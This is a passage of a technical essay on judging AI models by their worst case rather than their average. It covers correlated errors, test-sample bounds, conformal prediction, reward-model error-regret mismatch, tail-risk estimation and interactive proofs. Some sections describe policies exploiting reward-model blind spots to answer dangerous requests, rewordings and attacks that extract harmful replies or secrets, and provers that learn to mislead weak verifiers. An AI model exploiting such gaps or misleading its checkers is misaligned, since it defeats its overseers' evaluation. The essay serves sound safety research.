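Of these reasons, only the presence of an opponent clearly supports scoring a policy in use by its worst case. The number of ways to fail and the tendency to be optimistic are reasons to correct an estimate. The cryptographer's method and the logistic curve help researchers choose problems, but neither implies that the worst case is likely.

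In the comments, one reader objects that worst-case problems in machine learning are usually impossible to solve, because no method can predict well in every possible world. Another replies that low worst-case regret can still be a sensible goal, since regret is measured against the best available result. A further objection is that the policy with the best worst case may still be unacceptably bad. Commenters also disagree about the logistic curve, since an extra researcher may achieve more elsewhere if everyone else already works on the 50% case.

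### Copies that fail together

The 63% applies when uses fail independently, but copies of one model may all fail on the same input. Suppose the million uses consist of 1,000 situations, each faced by 1,000 copies that always act alike. The expected number of failures is still 1. The chance of any failure falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if any use fails, at least 1,000 fail together.

If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, identical copies and independent ones with the same average failure rate do the same expected harm, so the average is enough. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, identical copies are safer. But they are more dangerous if a thousand simultaneous failures do more than a thousand times the harm of one, for example by overwhelming the people who would repair the damage.

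Identical copies also make poor backups, because a majority vote can't correct an error they all make. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a shared mistake can look reliable because all the agents agree.

We can measure how much redundancy remains. If $N$ errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, now a correlation rather than the largest effect of a decision, their mean has variance $\sigma^2(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$. The same variance would result from

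$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, let copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even infinitely many would be worth only $1/0.70$, or about 1.4. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy alone. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

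The correlation between different models was about 0.40, so mixing models helps but doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among larger models and among models from the same company. In tests on financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that capability affects the correlation more than the company does. Two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. Using models from several companies may therefore offer less protection as the models improve.

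Redundancy can help even when failures are not independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs to the same specification and ran the 48 that passed a first test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had none. If failures had been independent, the same error rates would have averaged less than one failure per trio.

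### A person who rejects the average

Correlated errors also affect who bears the losses. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject one qualified applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five reject one in ten, although no lender's average error rate has changed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies this problem and notes that "try another place" then protects applicants much less than they would expect.

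An average combines gains and losses across people, but a person who loses doesn't receive the others' gains. In a thousand requests to the assistant that always answers, the 990 points earned on A and B don't help the ten users who each lose 20. Harsanyi would argue that someone with an equal chance of being any of the users would want the policy with the best average. This is a good reason to use the average when choosing a policy before anyone's situation is known, but it doesn't excuse a decision-maker from considering what they know about the person in front of them.

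Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that even when a rule is highly accurate, a decision-maker must consider whether a person is an exception before presuming that the rule suits them, and must do so more carefully when the possible harm is greater. They cite *Woodson v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a death sentence requires considering the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

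The right has three factors: how much the rule considers the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do. Expected utility covers much of this, since it also requires more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. Cen and Raghavan go further by making the decision-maker responsible for the quality of the evidence about that person. For example, a department that admits graduate students by their grades and undergraduate subject will miss good applicants who learned the field at work. The rule may still be better on average if reading applications is expensive and such applicants are rare. But an applicant can reasonably object that the department never looked at their work experience, even if it would have rejected them anyway.

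## What test samples can show about a single input

Developers usually test a policy on a random sample of inputs. If it fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent tests is again $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, we can rule out every value of $p$ that would have made a clean test less than 5% likely, which leaves

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If a policy passes on all 3,000 test inputs, the upper limit on its failure rate is just under 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A policy with a higher failure rate would pass on all 3,000 less than one time in 20.

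| Clean tests | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Chance that the test included a given one-in-a-million input |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 26% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 95% |

The limit applies to the average failure rate over inputs. A policy that always fails on one input that occurs one time in a million passes the test of 3,000 sampled inputs almost as often as a policy that never fails. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% could always fail on a thousand such inputs. Two models can also agree on nearly all sampled inputs and still differ on inputs that someone chooses.

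Even for the average, the limit depends on how the tester drew and judged the sample. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists ten matters to settle before modeling reliability, including what counts as a failure, how to judge an output, whether interactions depend on one another, and how long a result stays valid as versions change. For example, if the 3,000 tests are 30 rewordings each of 100 questions, and all rewordings of a question fail together, the test has only 100 independent draws and the limit rises to about 3%. If the tests are independent but the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

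### Testing one input many times

A tester can run the policy repeatedly on one input. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate on that input is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the runs show nothing about any other input.

When a language model samples its replies, a single run shows very little about how it handles an input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

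Sampling 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose harmful replies have probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one, and the ratio is the same for every harmful reply. About 100 of 500 samples are then harmful, each counts as 1/2,000 of a reply, and the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500=0.0001$. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful replies. In their experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

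An estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording.

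### Coverage on average and at each input

The sharpest formal results on single inputs concern conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers meant to contain the true one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. The input $X$ is the patient's age, history and symptoms, and the answer $Y$ is the actual drop.

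In the simplest version, the doctor fits any prediction model to some past patients and measures its errors on others. Suppose there are 99 patients in this second group, and the 90th smallest error is 8 mmHg. For each new patient, the doctor reports the model's prediction plus or minus 8 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the errors, so there is a 90% probability that it is among the 90 smallest and therefore at most 8 mmHg. The argument works for any population and any prediction model, though a bad model produces wide intervals.

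This is a guarantee of average coverage. If $C(X)$ is the predicted set and $1-\alpha$ is the target, it says that

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

Coverage at each input, which statisticians call conditional coverage, requires

$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

for every $x$, apart from a set of inputs with total probability zero. Both probabilities also average over the data used to build the sets.

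Average coverage can meet its target even when coverage is poor for many people. If the intervals contain the true answer for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of the rest, average coverage is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.90$. A doctor who promised 90% coverage has kept the promise, although the intervals are wrong for 55% of patients in the smaller group. Barber and colleagues describe a worse case, in which every interval for patients under 25 is wrong and higher coverage of older patients keeps the average on target.

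### Why coverage at every input is impossible

A method is "distribution-free" if its guarantee holds whatever the true distribution of inputs and answers. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman: if such a method guarantees coverage at each input, its prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability on its own. When inputs are continuous, that means almost every input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats the result as a fundamental limit.

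For any input $x$ and any answer $y$, however absurd, we can construct a second world that is identical to the real one except in a tiny region around $x$, where the true answer is always $y$. If the region has probability one in a million, a sample of 3,000 misses it 99.7% of the time, and the data then look the same in both worlds. A method that guarantees 95% coverage at $x$ must include $y$ at least 95% of the time in the second world. Since the data differ between the worlds only 0.3% of the time, the method must also include $y$ at least 94.7% of the time in the real one.

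But $y$ could have been any number, so every number has to be in the set at least 94.7% of the time. The expected length of the set is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Pr\big(y\in C(x)\big)\,dy,$$

which is infinite. One way to satisfy the guarantee is to ignore the data, outputting all the real numbers with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise.

Prompts are finite strings, so they are discrete rather than continuous, but the argument works almost as well for any prompt that is too rare to be likely to appear in the sample. For example, if a true-or-false question has probability one in a million and the sample size is 3,000, each answer must be in the set at least 94.7% of the time. The set must therefore contain both answers, which makes it useless, at least 89.4% of the time.

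The theorem assumes nothing about how the answer at one input relates to the answers nearby. If the doctor can assume that similar patients respond similarly, coverage at each input can be achieved in the limit as the sample grows. Any guarantee for a single unseen input needs some assumption of this kind, as does any estimate of worst-case performance from data. That assumption may suit blood pressure better than language models, since a small change in wording altered the replies so much in the experiments by Angell and colleagues.

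### Guarantees for groups

A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. As with the earlier bound on regret at a single input, a strict enough average guarantees this. If the sets miss the true answer at most $\alpha\delta$ of the time overall, they miss it at most $\alpha$ of the time in any such group. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, the doctor would need 99.5% coverage overall. For groups as small as 1%, she would need 99.95%. These sets may be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that, with continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

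Useful guarantees are possible when the designer lists the groups in advance. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this group-conditional coverage. If the groups are separate age bands, the doctor can repeat the procedure within each band. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group that includes the patient. They also show how rich the collection of groups can be, as measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of sampled patients in the smallest group, the intervals are close to the best of their form. If it is more than about twice the sample size, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again forces the wide intervals.

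Later methods handle overlap more efficiently. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) replaces the single margin of error with a function of the input, fitted to the chosen groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets people belong partly to a group and lets groups depend on the answer as well as the input. Its coverage error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per group, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

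Coverage guarantees for very small groups need impractically large samples. For a finite interval with 95% coverage, the basic procedure needs at least 19 measured errors in the group. If the group makes up one in a million of the population, collecting that many takes a random sample of about 19 million. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites a bound that also requires more samples as the group's share shrinks. With $d$ adjustable terms and $n$ samples, coverage in a represented group with a share of at least $1/K$ differs from the target by at most $Kd/(n+1)$. For $d=10$, guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point of the target takes about 100,000 samples for groups of 1% and a billion for groups of one in a million.

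### A reward model that is accurate on average

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Training alone can break this assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, developers first train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This second step changes which responses occur, so the reward model may score responses that were extremely rare in its training data.

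A reward model can have a low average error even though the policy that maximises it has high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 conference paper, calls this an "error-regret mismatch". Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability of situation $s$ and action $a$ in the reward model's data, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error as a share of the range of true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

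The paper has a positive theorem. If $D$ gives every situation and action a positive probability, then for any regret limit $L$ above zero, a small enough average error guarantees regret below $L$. Lukas, one of its authors, gives the condition in a summary:

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}(J)}{\mathrm{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The factors before the minimum multiply to at most $1/\sqrt2$, so the probability of the rarest action largely determines the result. If that probability is one in a million and $L$ is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. If each prediction were either exactly right or completely wrong, confirming this would take more than 40 million tests with no errors. The condition is tight up to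 a factor of $\sqrt2$, so a better proof could not relax it by more than that.

The negative theorem fixes the average error first. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and the situations and actions it produces have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data. Then this bad policy is optimal for some reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. That reward model gives the bad policy's actions a very high reward and is correct everywhere else. The two theorems are compatible because every fixed distribution with full coverage has some tiny error that is safe, but no fixed error is small enough for every distribution.

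Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some will be almost absent from the data. Suppose one harmful style makes up one in 100,000 training examples, and the reward model gives it the highest score instead of the lowest. That adds 0.00001 to the average error, and a test on 3,000 examples has a 3% chance of including the style. But a policy trained to maximise the reward could answer every dangerous request in that style.

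Collecting better data may not be enough. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that share no situations and actions, no data distribution is safe. The probabilities a distribution assigns to each policy's situations and actions can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy must get $\varepsilon$ or less. At an average error of 0.1%, a thousand such policies are enough.

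Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, but the paper proves that the mismatch can occur even with this penalty. With the standard penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$, where $\hat R$ is the learned reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. A response with an original probability of one in a billion becomes more likely than all others together if its learned reward exceeds theirs by more than $\lambda\ln(10^9)$, or about $21\lambda$. Overrating that response by this much can add little to the reward model's average error, because people almost never rated it.

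These results are worst-case because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one conceivable reward model would cause the problem, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results do establish that a low test error on the original data does not by itself guarantee anything about the policy the second step produces.

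### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Drawing a test's inputs from actual use can make it more informative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests reveal little about how often a model will misbehave after release, because they cover too little, are unrepresentative, and usually look like tests. Their method takes conversations from an earlier release, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. The method still can't measure failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations.

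Another method is to oversample likely failures and correct for it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which questions a model is likely to get wrong, samples those more often, and reweights the results. It estimates error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 observed errors for that precision, or nearly 40 million tests at an error rate of 0.0254%. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

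Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model's behaviour crosses a severity threshold. They run a set of random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. They then multiply the shares that pass each step. If three steps each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the last set crosses the threshold, the estimate is $0.1^3\times0.2=0.0002$. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long responses. But the prompts come from random points in another model's representation of words, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

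A third approach extrapolates to failures that the test didn't contain. Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's "elicitation probability" $p$, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. This probability can be informative even if every sampled response was harmless. They convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

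Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-8}$, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. A straight line means it shrinks by a quarter again for each further factor of ten, to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04%.

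Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error over all forecasts was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), because some were far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

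In most of these experiments, the harmful behaviour was one specific sentence, whose probability takes little computation to find. Angell and colleagues replace that probability with their estimate of the probability of any harmful reply. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk on the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% had other versions of itself in the 30%.

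Jones and colleagues assume that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they did not study users who adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when the distribution is the same. The forecast extends a straight line, and the scores may not follow that line far enough. The test may also lack a rare kind of input that produces the highest scores in use, so that the line describes only the common kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, picked to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

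No forecasting method that sees only common inputs can succeed if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that forecasts of its behaviour on rare inputs are more accurate. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

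A more accurate forecast does not imply a safer model. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard and used a fixed split of the prompts, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method prevents much of this by using a training signal only if it would lower the risk on that prompt. The method also needs training sets that are as large as the deployment it simulates and include the rare attacks. In the experiment, the new passwords were tested against the same kinds of attacks as in training. Small tests can then give good forecasts for the trained model, but only after the developer has found examples of the rare inputs.

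## Checking each answer with a proof

Bob, the student who got the answer 42 from a language model, can't tell from tests on other questions whether 42 is right. He could check the answer itself, which for some problems takes much less work than solving them. Suppose a model outputs $C$ as the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying $A$ and $B$ again in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether $A(Br)=Cr$. This test, known as Freivalds' check, takes about three million multiplications.

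Suppose $C$ has an error in row $i$ and column $j$, and fix every entry of $r$ except the $j$th. In row $i$, the gap between the two sides of the test changes when the $j$th entry switches from 0 to 1, so the gap can be zero for at most one of these values. A wrong product therefore passes at most half the time, and it passes ten independent tests less than once in a thousand. These bounds hold even for a wrong product designed to fool the checker, provided the checker picks $r$ after receiving $C$.

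### Completeness and soundness

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985, extend this principle to a much wider range of problems. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie, claims that $y$ is the right answer to $x$. A verifier with limited computing power asks the prover questions, often random ones, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

The verifier must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, for every $x$, an honest prover can always get it to accept the right answer. Soundness requires that

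$$\Pr\big[\text{the verifier accepts }y\text{ for }x\big]\le s$$

for every $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every prover. The number $s$ is the soundness error. The probability comes only from random choices made during the conversation, so the bound doesn't depend on how often $x$ arrives. If the verifier repeats the whole conversation $k$ times with fresh random choices and accepts only if every round succeeds, the error falls to $s^k$.

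In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. But the honest prover may need far more computing power than anyone has, so the theorem doesn't imply that a trained model could act as the prover.

### A model as the prover

Amit and colleagues train a model to play the prover, which gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's questions about it. People write the verifier by hand and prove its soundness. The model's "verifiability" is the probability $b$ that the verifier accepts when the model produces both the answer and the proof for an input drawn from the input distribution.

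Soundness holds for every input, so a wrong answer to a one-in-a-million question is as likely to be caught as a wrong answer to a common one. But verifiability is an average over inputs, so $b$ would hardly change if the model couldn't prove anything on rare questions.

Verifiability also limits how often the model can be wrong. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct. The verifier accepts at most all of these and a share $s$ of the rest, so

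$$b\le c+(1-c)\,s\le c+s,$$

and therefore $c\ge b-s$. If the verifier accepts 96% of answers and has a soundness error of 1%, at least 95% of the answers are correct. A developer can estimate $b$ by running the verifier on a sample of questions, without knowing the right answer to any of them.

With the verifier, the user can act on accepted answers and refer the rest to a person. If acting on a wrong answer loses $D$, the expected loss from wrong answers is at most $sD$ on every input, however rare. With $D=20$ and $s=0.01$, this limit is 0.2. A model that never convinces the verifier also meets the limit, much as an assistant that refers every input to a person avoids every large loss.

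The definition also covers approximate answers. The verifier must then accept a perfect answer from an honest prover and reject, with high probability, any answer whose loss is above a threshold λ. It may accept or reject an imperfect answer whose loss is below λ.

### Two ways to train it

In the first method, transcript learning, the developer collects conversations in which an honest prover convinces the verifier, and trains the model to reproduce the prover's part. Each training step raises the probability that the model reproduces the whole transcript. This probability can't exceed $b$, because the verifier accepts every such transcript and may also accept other proofs.

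Amit and colleagues prove that the method reaches a verifiability of $1-\varepsilon$ after a number of samples proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^2$, where $C$ is the number of tokens the prover sends. A proof twice as long requires four times as many samples. The theorem assumes that the probability of matching the transcript is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

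If the honest prover is an efficient program, the developer can run it to get transcripts. Otherwise, the developer may be able to choose a solution first and build the problem from it. For example, it is hard to factor $p-1$ for a large prime $p$, but easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how the examples were generated instead of a general method.

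The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. The model produces its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise, the gradient of verifiability is

$$\nabla b=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Acc}\cdot\nabla\log\Pr(\text{the model's messages})\big].$$

Rejected attempts contribute nothing, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. The developer can get around this by starting with transcript learning.

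Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this second method. However, the reward doesn't always amount to a proof. A program that compares the model's answer with a stored solution can train the model, but it can't check the answer to a new question.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Their experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, which had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof that $y$ is the greatest common divisor of $x_0$ and $x_1$ is a pair of integers $z_0$ and $z_1$. The verifier accepts if

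$$z_0x_0+z_1x_1=y$$

and $y$ divides both $x_0$ and $x_1$. For 212 and 159, the model can prove the answer 53 with the pair 1 and −1, since $212-159=53$ and 53 divides both numbers.

No wrong answer can pass the check, so the soundness error is zero. Any sum of the form $z_0x_0+z_1x_1$ is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of $x_0$ and $x_1$, and any number that divides both $x_0$ and $x_1$ also divides their greatest common divisor. An answer that passes is therefore a positive number that is both a multiple and a divisor of the greatest common divisor, so it must equal it.

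The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Verifier feedback was slow. The run took more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. (The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, with starting points of 40% and 48% and final values of 78.3% and 79.3%.)

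The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor and the proof by repeated division. The training examples showed only the first few steps. But the models proved more answers than they could have by running only those steps, so they must have learned something beyond them.

A rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers, but only 1.2% of answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. Even for the best model, roughly two thirds of the rejected answers were correct. A user who refers every rejected answer to a person is therefore sending them many correct answers that the model failed to prove, along with its mistakes.

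### How much an accepted answer can be trusted

When the soundness error $s$ is above zero, the verifier can accept a wrong answer, and the probability that an accepted answer is wrong can be much higher than $s$. Suppose $s=0.01$ and, on some class of questions, the model gets one answer in a thousand right and can prove every right answer. Out of 100,000 answers, the verifier accepts the 100 right ones and up to 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so up to $999/1{,}099$, or about 91%, of the accepted answers are wrong.

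| Independent checks | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Share of accepted answers that are wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 91% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Wrong accepted answers make up at most a share $s$ of all answers, so they make up at most $s/b$ of the accepted ones. With $b=0.96$, this bound is about 1%. In the difficult class, the verifier accepts only about 1.1% of answers, so the same soundness error gives almost no assurance. A user who knows only the overall $b$ can't tell which case applies. Making $s$ small enough solves this, because the class then hardly matters. If $s$ is one in a million, at most one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong, even in a class with an acceptance rate of 0.1%.

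Trying again after a rejection also weakens the guarantee. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer is rejected can generate another or find a better model. If the model always gets the question wrong and each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within 100 attempts is 63%. Requiring each answer to pass two independent checks lowers this to about 1%.

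### Verifiers that learn from examples

Many useful tasks have no hand-written verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the example of checking whether a program matches a description in ordinary language. A weak but trusted model acts as the verifier and questions a stronger, untrusted one. The verifier learns from labelled examples of correct and incorrect programs.

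Training could lower the verifier's expected loss or its worst-case loss, where the loss on each input is its error rate. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be its highest probability of rejecting any correct program, and $\varepsilon_s$ its highest probability of accepting any incorrect one. Hammond and Adam-Day define a game with the losses

$$\text{verifier: }\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s,\qquad\text{prover: }\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_s.$$

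Both players gain when the verifier accepts a correct program, but the prover also gains when the verifier accepts an incorrect one. The verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then responds, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

They call a proof system valid if $\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s<1$, where $\varepsilon_s$ has to hold against every prover. A verifier that accepts at random, without looking at the program, has a sum of 1, so a valid system only needs to do better than that. Their main theorem states that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of the game. The approximation is loose, because they set the tolerance in the proof wide enough to include every system with a total error below 1.

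Such a system may be of little use in a single conversation. If the verifier accepts every correct program with probability at least 0.7 and every incorrect one with probability at most 0.6, the user would have to repeat the conversation about 250 times and count the acceptances to bring both error rates down to about 5%. Repetition works only because the two limits hold for every input. If the verifier always accepted a particular incorrect program, repeating the conversation would never reveal the error.

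Minimising average loss can select an invalid system. Suppose 99% of programs are correct, and the developer can choose between two verifiers. The first accepts every program, so its average error is 1% and its $\varepsilon_s$ is 1. The second rejects every incorrect program and 5% of the correct ones, whatever they are. The second is valid, but its average error is 4.95%, so minimising average loss selects the first.

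### When low average loss is enough

Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions under which training on average loss also gives a low worst-case loss. First, the worst loss on a large enough sample must be close to the worst loss on any input, for every strategy the players might learn. Second, the strategy with the lowest average loss on the sample must have a worst loss on that sample within some margin $\rho$ of the lowest attainable. With enough data, that strategy's worst-case loss over all inputs is then within about $\rho$ of the best possible.

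The first condition holds if similar inputs always have similar losses and the inputs can be divided into a finite number of small regions, with the sample including an input from every region. If there are a million regions, each with probability one in a million, covering all of them with 95% confidence takes about 17 million samples. The assumption about similar inputs is hard to satisfy for programs, because a tiny change often turns a correct program into an incorrect one. In the data for the experiment below, half of the bugs took no more than seven single-character edits to insert.

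The assistant that must treat every request alike violates the second condition. The policy that does best on average loses 20 on requests of kind C, which the assistant would avoid by referring every request. The margin $\rho$ is therefore 20, and the guarantee is useless.

The alternative is to replace the random sample with an adversary that picks the correct program and the incorrect program on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that adding this third player doesn't change the approximate equilibria between prover and verifier. The proof assumes that the adversary can produce any input and always finds the worst, but a trained adversary would find only some of the failures. The adversary also needs correctness labels, which may be hard to get for the unusual programs it generates.

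### Code checking with language models

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one in which a model had inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained both on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

All the protocols tested gave somewhat better average accuracy than a verifier trained alone. The gain was largest, at around 11%, for the game described above and for a version in which the verifier questions two provers separately.

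The researchers also ran each test program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the verifier trained alone, and the version with two provers had the fewest. When the researchers sometimes replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one during training, average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others, but the number of programs on which the verifier was always wrong fell for every protocol.

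Counting the test programs on which the verifier fails ten times in a row is a much weaker measure than the worst-case loss in the theorem. The count would miss a program on which the verifier is wrong 90% of the time about two times in three, and it doesn't cover programs outside the test set. The training also didn't use an adversary or aim directly at the worst case. The experiment supports the claim that questioning a stronger model helps a weak verifier, but it doesn't establish a soundness error for any of these verifiers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and add that it partly trains the prover to mislead.

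### People who make mistakes while checking

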